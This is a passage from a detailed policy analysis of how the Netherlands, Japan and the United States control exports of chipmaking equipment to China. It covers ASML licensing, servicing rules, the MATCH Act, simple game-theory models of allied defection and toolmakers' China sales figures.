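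Van Leeuwen did not say which machines were affected. If the licences were Dutch ones for immersion machines, they must have covered the NXT:2000i or something newer, because the Dutch did not yet require licences for the two older models. The regulation clearly allowed the minister to revoke a licence on security policy grounds. The Dutch side has still not confirmed whether Washington asked for this revocation. The revocation shows that a Dutch licence is less secure than a signed contract, because the minister who grants it can withdraw it before the machine ships.

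### Why adopt a restriction that another country already imposes?

While the new Dutch system was in force, the United States extended its own controls to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, two ASML machines that the Dutch government had decided not to control. In October 2023, BIS cut the de minimis threshold to zero for the class of lithography machine that includes them, so ASML needed an American licence to supply either one to a Chinese factory making advanced logic chips.

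The way out was the exception for countries that put such machines on their own lists.

Suppose a Chinese factory making advanced chips orders an NXT:1980i in early 2024. ASML needs permission from BIS if the machine is not on the Dutch list, and from the Dutch government if it is. Since ASML needs permission either way, most of the commercial damage has already happened, but the Dutch government can still affect who gives the permission and on what policy. It judges sales case by case, while the American government usually starts from a presumption of refusal. If the Dutch government would rather make these decisions itself, listing the machine is the better choice, even if it thinks the original American restriction was a mistake.

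The Netherlands extended its licensing rules to more of ASML's immersion machines in September 2024, adding those with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, signed the amendment on 2 September. It was published in the Staatscourant on 6 September as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) and took effect the next day. Also on 6 September, ASML confirmed in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would apply to the Dutch government "rather than the US government" for licenses for the two models affected. ASML called this a technical change, expected no effect on its financial outlook, and cited section 734.4(a)(3) of the American regulations, the clause with the zero threshold.

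An analysis in Domino Theory that September attributes the American claim to the Foreign Direct Product Rule instead. ASML's citation is more reliable, because the exception for countries with their own controls is in the de minimis clause. The article's main argument, which doesn't depend on that point, is that the Dutch move was an attempt to regain room for manoeuvre. It adds that dealing with two licensing authorities had been a nuisance for ASML. It also cautions against taking the company's calm statement at face value, since ASML had lost $43 billion of market value in one day that July on news of possible new controls.

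Klever never cited a wish to take the decision back from Washington. "I've made this decision for reasons of security," she said in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), which stressed that the measure was "not an export ban". According to the gazette, the older machines can also help make chips for advanced military uses. This is plausible, since Domino Theory describes Huawei and SMIC using these models, with repeated exposures, to make China's most advanced chips. Either motive could have led to the amendment, so the amendment doesn't show which mattered more. But the government had left these machines out of its controls in June 2023 and added them only after Washington had claimed authority over them, which suggests that the wish to take back the decision played a part.

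Regaining the decision had drawbacks for the Netherlands. The American clause covered these machines only when they were meant for making advanced logic chips. The Dutch requirement covers every export of them outside the EU, whatever the factory makes, so ASML now needs permission even for sales the clause would have left alone. The US government also wrote the exception and could withdraw it, which gives the Dutch government a reason not to approve too many exports.

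Laurens Dassen, an MP for the party Volt, questioned Klever about the American role. He argued that Chinese firms could make advanced chips only by combining older ASML machines with American etching tools, which American companies had been free to export for years after Washington began pressing the Dutch over EUV. He asked whether she had raised this with the Americans and whether they had promised anything in return. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), Klever cited confidentiality on both points but wrote that the Netherlands "ultimately decides" its own export control policy. Three months later, Prime Minister Dick Schoof was blunter, telling an interviewer for Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the "Biden administration pushed very hard," though he also described the two countries as "aligned" on China.

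### The additions of 2025

On 15 January 2025, six weeks after the American rules of December 2024, the Dutch government published another extension of its export controls, which took effect on 1 April. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added measuring and inspection tools, including systems that can find defects of 21 nm or less on large patterned wafers and systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm. Factories use these tools to find out why chips are failing, so losing them would probably lower a factory's yield even if it kept all its lithography machines. The amendment also covered more deposition tools, some cleaning tools, and software for optimising the patterns on DUV masks.

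One new entry covers equipment that raises the output of a listed lithography machine by at least 1%, measured in wafers per hour. Without this entry, a factory that couldn't buy another machine might have got some of the same benefit by upgrading the ones it had.

The ministry said the extension covered a "very limited" number of technologies, Meijer and Sterling report in *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*. ASML told them it expected no effect beyond what it had allowed for in December, when the American rules came out. This suggests the two sets of restrictions overlapped heavily, at least for ASML's products.

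The controls on immersion machines were purely Dutch until November 2025. In her letter of March 2023, Schreinemacher hoped to embed them at the European level but doubted that other member states would copy them, since few have such an industry. In September 2025 the European Commission moved some of the Dutch entries onto the EU's common list, with effect from 15 November. Every member state now has to require a licence for the newer immersion machines. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) shows that the class containing the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i stayed on the national list, along with the inspection tools. National governments, not Brussels, still grant the licences.

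| Equipment | Whose licence ASML needs to sell it to China |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands'; it has granted none for China since 2019, according to CSIS |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion machines | The Netherlands', since 1 September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | The United States', for advanced logic chips, under the October 2023 rule; the Netherlands', since 7 September 2024 |
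| Listed measuring and inspection tools | The Netherlands', since 1 April 2025 |

### Who decides whether ASML can repair a machine?

A lithography machine needs regular calibration, software updates and replacement parts, and ASML holds much of the knowledge and many of the tools for this work. A government that controls servicing therefore has some influence over machines it allowed to be exported years ago. In April 2024, Fortune reported that the United States was urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls. American law could restrict what American engineers did, but according to Domino Theory, the Foreign Direct Product Rule did not explicitly cover services after a sale. The United States therefore needed the Dutch government to restrict servicing by Dutch engineers working with Dutch parts.

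The Dutch regulation controls what servicing requires but has no separate ban on servicing. Klever told parliament that since September 2023 exporters have needed a licence for specially designed parts, software and technology for the listed machines. When the government added the two older models to the list in September 2024, the requirement also began to cover their parts and software, including those for machines already in China. She added that requiring a licence did not mean the government would stop issuing them. Officials consider the goods, the stated use and the user, as they do for a new machine.

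The Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) published the foreign ministry's answers to its written questions. The ministry doesn't require a licence for simpler lithography machine parts that are easy to buy elsewhere, because controlling them would achieve little. In principle a company can ship an uncontrolled part even to a Chinese defence firm, unless the company has signs of a link to weapons of mass destruction. The EU's arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989 and doesn't count as an embargo under the export regulation, so exporters don't have to report a suspected military use. The ministry calls deliveries to China's defence industry undesirable and can require a licence for a particular transaction, but it won't disclose how often it has done so.

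Licences come in two forms. An individual licence covers one transaction, with the product, value, user and use known in advance. A global licence covers a series of exports for a year, often to several users. Some global licences name no users. These exclude military users, and the exporter does part of the checking and must have an approved compliance programme. The minister or state secretary for foreign trade is responsible for every licence, but officials sign many on the politician's behalf, depending on the type of application and the destination.

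The ministry granted 740 licences for dual-use exports to China between October 2020 and October 2025. That figure reveals little about ASML because it covers all dual-use goods from any Dutch company, and the ministry counts Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as part of "China". Outsiders can read the detailed technical specifications in the Dutch control list, but they can't tell how often the ministry rejects applications because it refuses to publish that number. The ministry also declined to tell Nieuwsuur whether a new regulation on servicing was being prepared.

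### The Dutch position in 2026

In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the China committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn. In the letter, reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026), he asked the administration to curb the sales. If the machines were immersion models on either list, ASML would need a Dutch licence for each sale, and Moolenaar's complaint was about how the Dutch government might use the authority it had recovered.

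Dutch ministers announced no change of policy. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade, told parliament on 12 May that controls remained country-neutral, that officials judged every application on its merits and that export control was not an export ban. In the same answers, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026), he objected to the MATCH Act because it would apply American law to Dutch exports. By then, at least four foreign trade ministers from different cabinets had defended the policy in much the same words.

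In June Bloomberg reported that American officials had told ASML of their concern that EUV technology might have reached China despite the controls. Sjoerdsma would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence with him. In the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), dated 10 July, he wrote that the Dutch authorities act when enforcement gives them reason to, and that they had no such reason at the time. Asked by the MP, he also agreed that unproven allegations or foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls.

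## How did Japan align, and where do the three countries' rules still differ?

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool on 23 July 2023, about six weeks before the Dutch rule on immersion machines took effect. Both governments had joined the January understanding with the United States, but neither copied the American rules in full. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) attributes this partly to fear of Chinese retaliation, since companies from both countries do business in China.

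For weeks the Japanese government would not confirm any agreement. On 14 February Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister of economy, trade and industry, told reporters that Japan had made no decision. One reporter objected that China was the largest overseas market for Japanese chipmaking tools, with 33% of sales in fiscal 2021, and that an agreement with the United States had crushed Japan's chip industry once before. Nishimura replied that his ministry (METI) had asked companies about the American rules and had heard of no significant direct impact, according to METI's transcript, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023).

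METI published a draft on 31 March, issued the final rule on 23 May and gave exporters two more months to prepare. The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis that found China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the tools came from the Netherlands and Japan.

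### The 23 types of tool

The counts below come from the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. The examples come from *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese company that sells export control software.

| Step | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Tools for cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and ruthenium layers; atomic-layer deposition |
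| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines; resist coaters and developers designed for EUV; EUV pellicles |
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Etching | 3 | Tools for deep, narrow holes; tools for three-dimensional structures |
| Annealing | 1 | Heat treatment that removes voids from thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Equipment for checking EUV masks |

Japan's list doesn't separate the tools that are Japanese specialities from those it controls to protect American firms from backfilling, but the market gives a fair idea of which are which. The lithography entries cover Japanese strengths, namely Nikon's immersion machines and Tokyo Electron's resist coaters and developers. Tokyo Electron probably lost few sales in China from the restriction on EUV coaters and developers, because they are of little use without an EUV machine and ASML cannot ship one there. The restriction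 would matter more if China built its own EUV machine.

Deposition and etching tools account for 14 of the 23 types on Japan's list, and American firms lead in both. The United States had added deposition tools to its own control list the previous October. These entries therefore look like the main protection against backfilling, in which Japanese firms would take sales that American firms had lost to the controls. They still cost Japanese firms some business, since Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric also make deposition tools.

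### Why the rule does not name China

Japan requires a licence for every destination, but exporters can use bulk licences with simplified procedures for 42 countries and territories. Hamamoto identifies these as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Exports to the other 160 or so, including China, need individual licences. This lets Japan apply stricter rules to China without naming it.

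Nishimura defended this approach on 4 April 2023, after China protested. According to METI's transcript, he said that the measure covered all regions and that Japan had no particular country in mind and did not intend to follow the United States. He also said it was not an export ban, because a sale could go ahead if officials found no risk of military use.

Some Japanese officials also disliked the American method. According to Domino Theory, one from the industry ministry told Reuters of "an odd discomfort" with it and argued that "all you need to do is control the item". Verdict cites another reason from the same interview, that Japan cannot sanction particular countries unless they are directly involved in a conflict. Japan's export order has a separate entry for Russia and Belarus, which fits that explanation. Japan probably also wanted to avoid Chinese retaliation.

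How strictly METI treats Chinese orders is less clear. In July 2023 a second official told Reuters (*As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*) that Japan would allow exports whenever possible and would not use the American presumption of denial. Hamamoto, writing three years later, thinks that licences for advanced tools bound for China are hard to get in practice. Both could be right if officials look for reasons to approve but often find a military risk.

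### What Japan has added since 2023

In April 2024 METI announced plans for further chip controls, and China's commerce ministry objected (TechNode, 2024). That September Japan began controlling items related to quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. Domino Theory found almost no media coverage of the change, although very similar US controls had attracted plenty a few days earlier.

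A larger round followed in 2025. The January proposal, which CSIS translated as *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, covered testing and measurement tools, design software, materials and chips. The new controls took effect on 28 May and also covered mask-writing tools and nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist with a mould and so needs no EUV light. Hamamoto places gate-all-around and quantum items in this round and omits the September 2024 round, so the two rounds may overlap.

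Since 9 October 2025, Japan has also required exporters to check the end use and end user of certain goods that are not on its control list, including ordinary integrated circuits and inspection equipment, even when they sell to China or other destinations outside the trusted group. METI also expanded its End User List, which exporters consult during these checks, by 87 names to 835. The list now includes, for the first time, organisations that raise concerns about conventional weapons.

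This brings Japan somewhat closer to the American system, but Japan's End User List has a weaker effect than the US Entity List. A listing alerts exporters to a weapons risk, which may lead to a licence requirement, but it doesn't generally restrict firms that make advanced chips.

In February 2026 Japan closed a loophole involving FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. These chips already needed a licence when sold alone, but an exporter could avoid this by building one into a larger product. METI's latest proposal, opened for comment on 19 October, includes a change to the wording on oscilloscopes.

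According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is the MATCH Act?*, none of Japan's changes to its control list in 2026 targeted chipmaking tools, at least up to early October. American pressure that year was mostly about those tools, so Tokyo doesn't seem to have responded to the bill by tightening its published list.

### Why Japan bargains differently from the Netherlands

Dutch controls mainly affect ASML and the deposition toolmaker ASM. Japan's 2023 rule affected about ten companies, according to the Taipei Times (2023), and they work at almost every step of chipmaking. METI had to weigh their different interests, and no single company's sales could dominate the debate as ASML's do in The Hague. The total cost to Japanese companies may still have been as large or larger. DIGITIMES expected the rule to hurt Japanese suppliers more than their American and Dutch rivals because the Japanese suppliers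 had larger market shares in China.

Japanese firms also compete directly with American ones. When METI approves the sale of a deposition or etching tool that an American firm may not sell, the Japanese supplier can take the American firm's customer. Dutch approvals don't have this effect in advanced lithography, where ASML has no American rival. American politicians therefore have a commercial grievance against Japan as well as a security one, and Japanese companies may suspect that Washington wants to protect its own industry.

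In October 2024, the leaders of the US House of Representatives' China committee warned Japan's ambassador in a letter that Washington might restrict Japanese companies itself, or deny American chip subsidies to toolmakers that sell to China (The Japan Times, 2024). They also rejected the argument that existing restrictions had materially hurt companies such as Tokyo Electron.

Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to avoid a quarrel. The United States is Japan's only treaty ally and keeps large forces in the country, and China is a neighbour. The Netherlands shares its American security guarantee with the rest of NATO and is much farther from China. Japan also wants foreign help in rebuilding its chip industry. In February 2023 Nishimura described 1.3 trillion yen of support for advanced chips, including investment in Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, and said that no country could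 invest on that scale alone.

Security dependence can't be the whole explanation, though. South Korea relies on American protection at least as heavily, yet BIS left it off the list of 33 exempt countries. And Japan declined to adopt the presumption of denial despite its dependence.

The two allies also negotiate differently. Dutch ministers have had to answer a long series of parliamentary questions about ASML, while Japan has worked largely through officials. METI and BIS discuss export controls under a broader trade partnership, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. Working through officials makes it easier for Tokyo to act without a public dispute, but China has still taken measures against Japan, such as the curbs on a chipmaking chemical described in ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against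 exports* (2026).

### Tokyo and the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would threaten both the Japanese and Dutch exemptions. The version a House committee approved in April 2026 would let the US government withdraw exemptions from allied countries that failed to align. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that, as of 8 December 2026, the bill was tied to the annual defence bill but might slip to 2027. It names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill could affect.

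Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, has campaigned openly against the bill. He told parliament in late November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), and he planned to lobby in Washington in the second week of December. Neither Xinhua nor IO+ quotes a Japanese official on the bill or reports whether Tokyo has objected in private.

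Nishimura said in 2023 that Japan had adopted the controls it considered necessary, applied them to all destinations, and judged exports by the risk of military use. A demand to restrict exports of certain tools to all of China would be hard to reconcile with that principle. But Japan could still accept much of what Washington wants by adding tools to its list and refusing more licences, without naming China or endorsing the American law.

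### The three sets of rules in late 2026

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional hearing that the United States could not let "other countries undermine US export controls by backfilling". He threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate, according to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025), which cites Nikkei. Kessler didn't specify which controls the allies had failed to match. His testimony doesn't establish that a Dutch or Japanese firm had replaced an American supplier, but the rules make that possible. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted in July 2026 that Chinese companies may still be able to buy from suppliers whose governments are more lenient.

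The table sets out the main differences. It combines the published rules with Allen and Goldston's comparison of legal powers.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Listed tools, and some unlisted goods for making advanced chips in China; claims authority over foreign tools but exempts 33 countries | EUV and most immersion machines; listed deposition, cleaning, measuring and inspection tools | The 23 types of 2023, plus later additions such as nanoimprint and mask-writing tools |
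| Named Chinese firms | Entity List, with stricter tool rules for marked firms | No national list; needs EU sanctions | End User List, for weapons concerns |
| Components | Parts for advanced chip factories and for Chinese toolmakers | Specially designed parts for listed machines; simple, widely available parts are free | Software designed for listed tools; products containing certain FPGAs; checks on other circuits |
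| Servicing | American firms need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even without American goods | No separate ban; licences for controlled parts, software and technology. **Unpublished:** any informal limits | No separate control on servicing advanced chipmaking. **Unpublished:** any informal limits |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Has treated them more leniently than Chinese-owned ones, but they now need more licences | No distinction in the rules. **Unpublished:** how far ownership affects decisions | Rules depend on destination and military risk. **Unpublished:** how far ownership affects decisions |
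| Licensing policy | Usually a presumption of denial for advanced chipmaking | Case by case. **Unpublished:** number of refusals | Case by case, with no presumption of denial as of 2023. **Unpublished:** any later change in practice |

American and Japanese rules differ in how they treat tools that are on no country's control list. Suppose a Chinese factory wants an unlisted cleaning machine, a simple one, for a line that makes advanced chips. An American supplier may need a licence because of what the factory will produce, but a Japanese supplier generally doesn't unless there is a weapons concern. Japan could add the machine to its list, but exporters would then need a licence to send it anywhere, including to factories making the simplest chips.

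Selling components to Chinese toolmakers might undermine the controls more over time than selling China a finished machine, because the components would help China build its own machines. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the three-way deal would not include controls specific to making chipmaking tools in China. A Chinese toolmaker could therefore buy unlisted Dutch or Japanese components that an American company could not sell it. The House version of the MATCH Act would have American officials examine parts such as DUV light sources and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place.

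The American rules have also become stricter for foreign companies that own chip factories in China. Three of these factories had a standing authorisation to receive American tools without individual licences, but BIS revoked it effective 31 December 2025, according to Hamamoto. A machine that needs an American licence to go to one of these factories may not need a Japanese one if Japan doesn't list its type.

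### Who may service which machines?

A Chinese factory that makes advanced chips might have three broken machines, one built by Lam Research, one by ASML and one by Tokyo Electron. The factory bought all three legally, but each maker's home government has since put that type of machine on its control list.

Under the US Persons Rule, Lam needs a licence from BIS even to send an engineer without spare parts, and BIS would probably refuse it. Fortune (2024) describes American firms as barred from this kind of repair.

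ASML can send a Dutch engineer without a licence for the visit, but it may need a Dutch licence for the parts, software or technology. Van Gerven suggests this may be one of the gaps Kessler had in mind, since the Dutch government reportedly still allowed servicing in June 2025.

Tokyo Electron is in a similar position. Japan has no equivalent of the US Persons Rule for advanced chipmaking, so the engineer's visit alone should not need a licence, but software for the repair might. In 2023 Japan began controlling programs designed for the newly listed tools, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The IEA's summary of that year's rules also mentions permits for "service transactions", which in Japanese export law means handing over controlled technology. The engineer might therefore need a permit to give the factory's staff detailed technical information, but not to do the physical repair.

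According to CSIS, the Netherlands and Japan, partly under American pressure, have taken significant and often discreet steps to restrict toolmakers from supplying and servicing advanced Chinese factories. If those steps include informal requests, companies such as Tokyo Electron may already be turning down repairs that they could lawfully make.

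## Why would an ally sell anyway, and what holds it back?

A country that refuses to sell China a chipmaking tool bears the whole cost of the lost sale but shares the security benefit with its allies. Each government is therefore tempted to sell and let others refuse. Two small models show how much this temptation depends on the number of suppliers. Their numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

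### Two rival suppliers

Suppose two allied countries, A and B, make tools that do the same job. If either sells to China, China's chip industry advances and each ally loses 3 in security. The loss is the same if both sell, because China needs only one source. A country that sells alone earns 4, but if both sell, they split the orders and earn 2 each.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B 1 |
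| **A sells** | A 1, B −3 | A −1, B −1 |

If B refuses, A gets 4 − 3 = 1 by selling and 0 by refusing. If B sells, A loses the 3 in security whatever it does, so it gets 2 − 3 = −1 by selling and −3 by refusing. A does better by selling in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore sell and get −1, although each would get 0 if both refused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can stop a country from selling, but how large it must be depends on what that country expects the other to do. If A trusts B to refuse, any penalty above 1 is enough. If A expects B to sell, the penalty has to exceed 2, because by refusing A would give up income without gaining any security. At a penalty of 1.5, both countries might refuse or both might sell, depending on whether they trust each other.

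The prospect of later losses also discourages selling. A country that sells while its ally holds back gains 1 in the first year, but if the ally then starts selling as well, it loses 1 in every later year. Selling is therefore a bad choice unless the government cares mainly about the first year or expects its ally to take a long time to notice. The secrecy around Dutch and Japanese licensing makes such sales harder to notice.

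The United States took a risk in October 2022 when it refused to sell before its allies did. In the model, this leaves the other supplier choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0. CSIS called the move "a major diplomatic gamble" and gave two reasons for it. Chinese chipmakers were buying tools as fast as they could, and waiting for the allies would have given them time to buy more. Washington also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself. Going first may have built trust, but it also made selling more profitable for other suppliers.

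### A single supplier

Now suppose only one country makes the tool. It earns 4 from a sale and loses 3 in security, so it nets 1. Its ally earns nothing and loses 3. The sale leaves them 2 worse off in total, so both can gain from a deal to prevent it. The supplier would give up the sale in return for any payment above 1, and the ally would pay up to 3. A credible threat of a penalty above 1 would also prevent the sale. The supplier has no rival, so it doesn't have to guess what another seller will do.

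The bargain depends on how dangerous the supplier thinks the sale is. If it puts its own security loss at 1 instead of 3, it nets 3 from selling, and its ally can no longer offer a payment that leaves both better off. If it puts the loss at 5, it will refuse without payment. Persuading the supplier can therefore cost less than paying it, which may be why American officials gave Mark Rutte an intelligence report in 2019. Chinese penalties make a refusal harder to obtain. If the supplier puts its security loss at 3 and expects Beijing to punish a refusal with a further loss of 1, its ally must pay it more than 2 to refuse.

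EUV machines are close to this case, since only ASML sells them. Deposition and etching tools are closer to the first, because Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in both.

### Three suppliers or three inputs

The same logic applies to larger groups. Suppose three countries make interchangeable tools, and each holds firm with probability 0.9. China needs only one of them to give in, so denial works only if all three hold:

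0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

Now suppose that China needs three different inputs and each country has a monopoly on one of them. Denial fails only if all three give in:

1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.999

Both calculations treat the countries' decisions as independent, which is a poor assumption for allies. They answer to the same American government, face the same Chinese threats and watch each other. If one starts selling, the others have less reason to hold out.

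Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock that makes all three sell, such as an American deal with Beijing. Otherwise each decides separately, and its overall probability of holding firm stays at 0.9. Denial then works with probability 0.81 for the interchangeable tools and 0.95 for the three monopolies. Compared with fully independent decisions, the shared shock makes denial more likely to work for interchangeable tools, because the failures bunch together instead of being spread over many occasions. For the three monopolies, it raises the chance of failure from one in a thousand to one in twenty, though they are still the safer arrangement.

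### How much the toolmakers sell to China

The best data on the temptation to sell come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee was arguing for tighter controls, but it took its figures from the five largest toolmakers themselves. China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue, up from about $23 billion and a quarter of their revenue in 2022. State-owned firms did most of this buying, so Beijing may be able to steer orders towards a country that departs from the allies' shared controls.

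| China's share | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest toolmakers, revenue | about 25% | – | 39% | – |
| ASML, total sales | – | 26% | 36% | 29% |
| ASML, immersion machines sold | 26% | 45% | 70% | – |
| Tokyo Electron, revenue | – | – | 44% | – |
| Applied Materials, revenue | – | – | 36% | – |

The figures for Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials come from the same investigation, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The companies' fiscal years don't cover exactly the same months, so small differences between their figures mean little.

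Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 sales range from 27% to nearly a third. In its annual report, ASML (2025) recorded €9.52 billion of sales in China out of a total of €32.67 billion, or 29%. The higher figure counts only sales of machines, leaving out servicing and upgrades. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* puts China at 33% of these system sales. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) gives the same 33% but wrongly describes it as a share of total sales.

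The 27% comes from CSIS and doesn't match either full-year figure. It matches the Chinese share of system sales that The Edge Singapore reported for the second quarter of 2025, so it may be a quarterly figure mistaken for an annual one. The best single figure for 2025 is 29%.

The two measures can also be used to estimate what ASML earns from servicing in China. ASML's *Financial performance* puts system sales at €24.5 billion, and 33% of that is about €8.1 billion. Subtracting this from the €9.52 billion leaves roughly €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades, or about 4% of ASML's total sales. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that servicing in China brings allied toolmakers as much as 25% of their income. That looks far too high for ASML, since 25% is what servicing and upgrades brought in worldwide. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)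 gives a usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which is much closer.

In January 2026, ASML expected China's share of its sales to fall to about 20% that year, according to Caixin Global. That would not necessarily mean anyone was holding back sales to China. By October, ASML expected total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). Even if it sold as much to China as in 2025, the share would drop to about 21%, because customers elsewhere are buying so much more.

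### Buying before the door closes

Customers who expect a ban buy early, as Chinese chipmakers did before October 2022 and again in the summer of 2023, while the Japanese and Dutch rules were pending. In 2024 they turned to the NXT:1980i, which the Dutch government did not control until September. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero.

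Some of these customers were replacing machines they could no longer get rather than stockpiling. ASML attributes the surge to working through a backlog of orders after it "underserved" China before 2022, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML's accounts give this some support. Its sales in Taiwan fell from €8.1 billion in 2023 to €4.4 billion in 2024, which would have freed capacity for Chinese orders and raised China's share of the total.

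But a backlog should shrink as ASML fills orders, and in 2025 Chinese demand still exceeded the company's expectations. Caixin Global notes that ASML had forecast China's share at about 25% as late as July. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, wrote in ASML's report that the DUV business in China had been "stronger than anticipated". Backlog and stockpiling probably both contributed.

When customers buy early, toolmakers collect several years of sales before a new rule takes effect, and their losses come later, when the customers' factories are already equipped. That may have made the controls easier for the Dutch and Japanese governments to accept, but it also meant that each control stopped less than it appeared to. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

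### Did allied firms take the Americans' customers?

The House Select Committee on the CCP thinks foreign toolmakers gained from American restraint. It looked at sales to Chinese companies that were on a US government restricted list at the time of the sale. Combined sales to these companies by Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Combined sales to them by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled, reaching $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron in 2024.

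Most of the two foreign firms' sales gains can't be backfilling, though they look like it. Those firms gained at least $2.8 billion in sales, while the American firms lost about $1 billion. ASML made most of the foreign sales, and a Chinese factory that bought an ASML scanner was not replacing an American one. Tokyo Electron is more likely to have backfilled, as the committee recognises.

The measure also rises whenever Washington restricts another company. YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND memory, was added to the Entity List in December 2022. Anything Tokyo Electron sold to YMTC in 2023 counts as a restricted sale, even if its sales to YMTC had been the same for years. The foreign total could therefore have grown a good deal even if no customer switched suppliers.

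The committee's report also contains a better comparison, which counts sales to every company that was on a list by February 2025, even if it was listed after buying the tools. These companies provided 20% of worldwide revenue in 2024 for two of the American toolmakers and 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. The Americans were just as dependent on these buyers, but had mostly sold to them before those companies were listed.

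Lam Research, an American toolmaker, is the clearest example. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to customers already on a list fell by about $900 million. Its sales to the wider group, which includes companies that Washington listed later, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that Lam shifted its business to new Chinese firms that had taken over the role of the restricted ones, but it does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. If the suspicion is right, Lam replaced much of its lost business itself and left less for Tokyo Electron to take.

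Chinese toolmakers also increased their share of their home market, from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, according to studies the committee cites. Part of that increase came before the October 2022 rules.

Tokyo Electron probably won some orders that American firms had to refuse, because it sells similar tools and faced fewer restrictions. Testing this would require sales by type of tool and by customer, before and after each rule, but the committee published only totals. Its partial figures for early 2025 show ASML and Tokyo Electron selling somewhat less to restricted companies than in 2024, but still more than in 2022.

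Allied governments could also question how firmly the United States was refusing licences. From January 2021 to late 2024, two unnamed toolmakers applied for 262 American licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or sent back without a decision. The committee thinks the approvals were very likely for less advanced tools, but an ally that wanted to keep selling could still cite them as a reason.

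### What a defector would lose

ChinaTalk notes that if a toolmaker defied American rules, the United States could in theory cut it off from American technology, fine it or seize its assets. That would cost the company far more than it earns in China.

Washington already has some control over ASML because the company uses American parts. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that in 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for several American licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. ASML could still supply most of what these customers needed by shipping it from the Netherlands.

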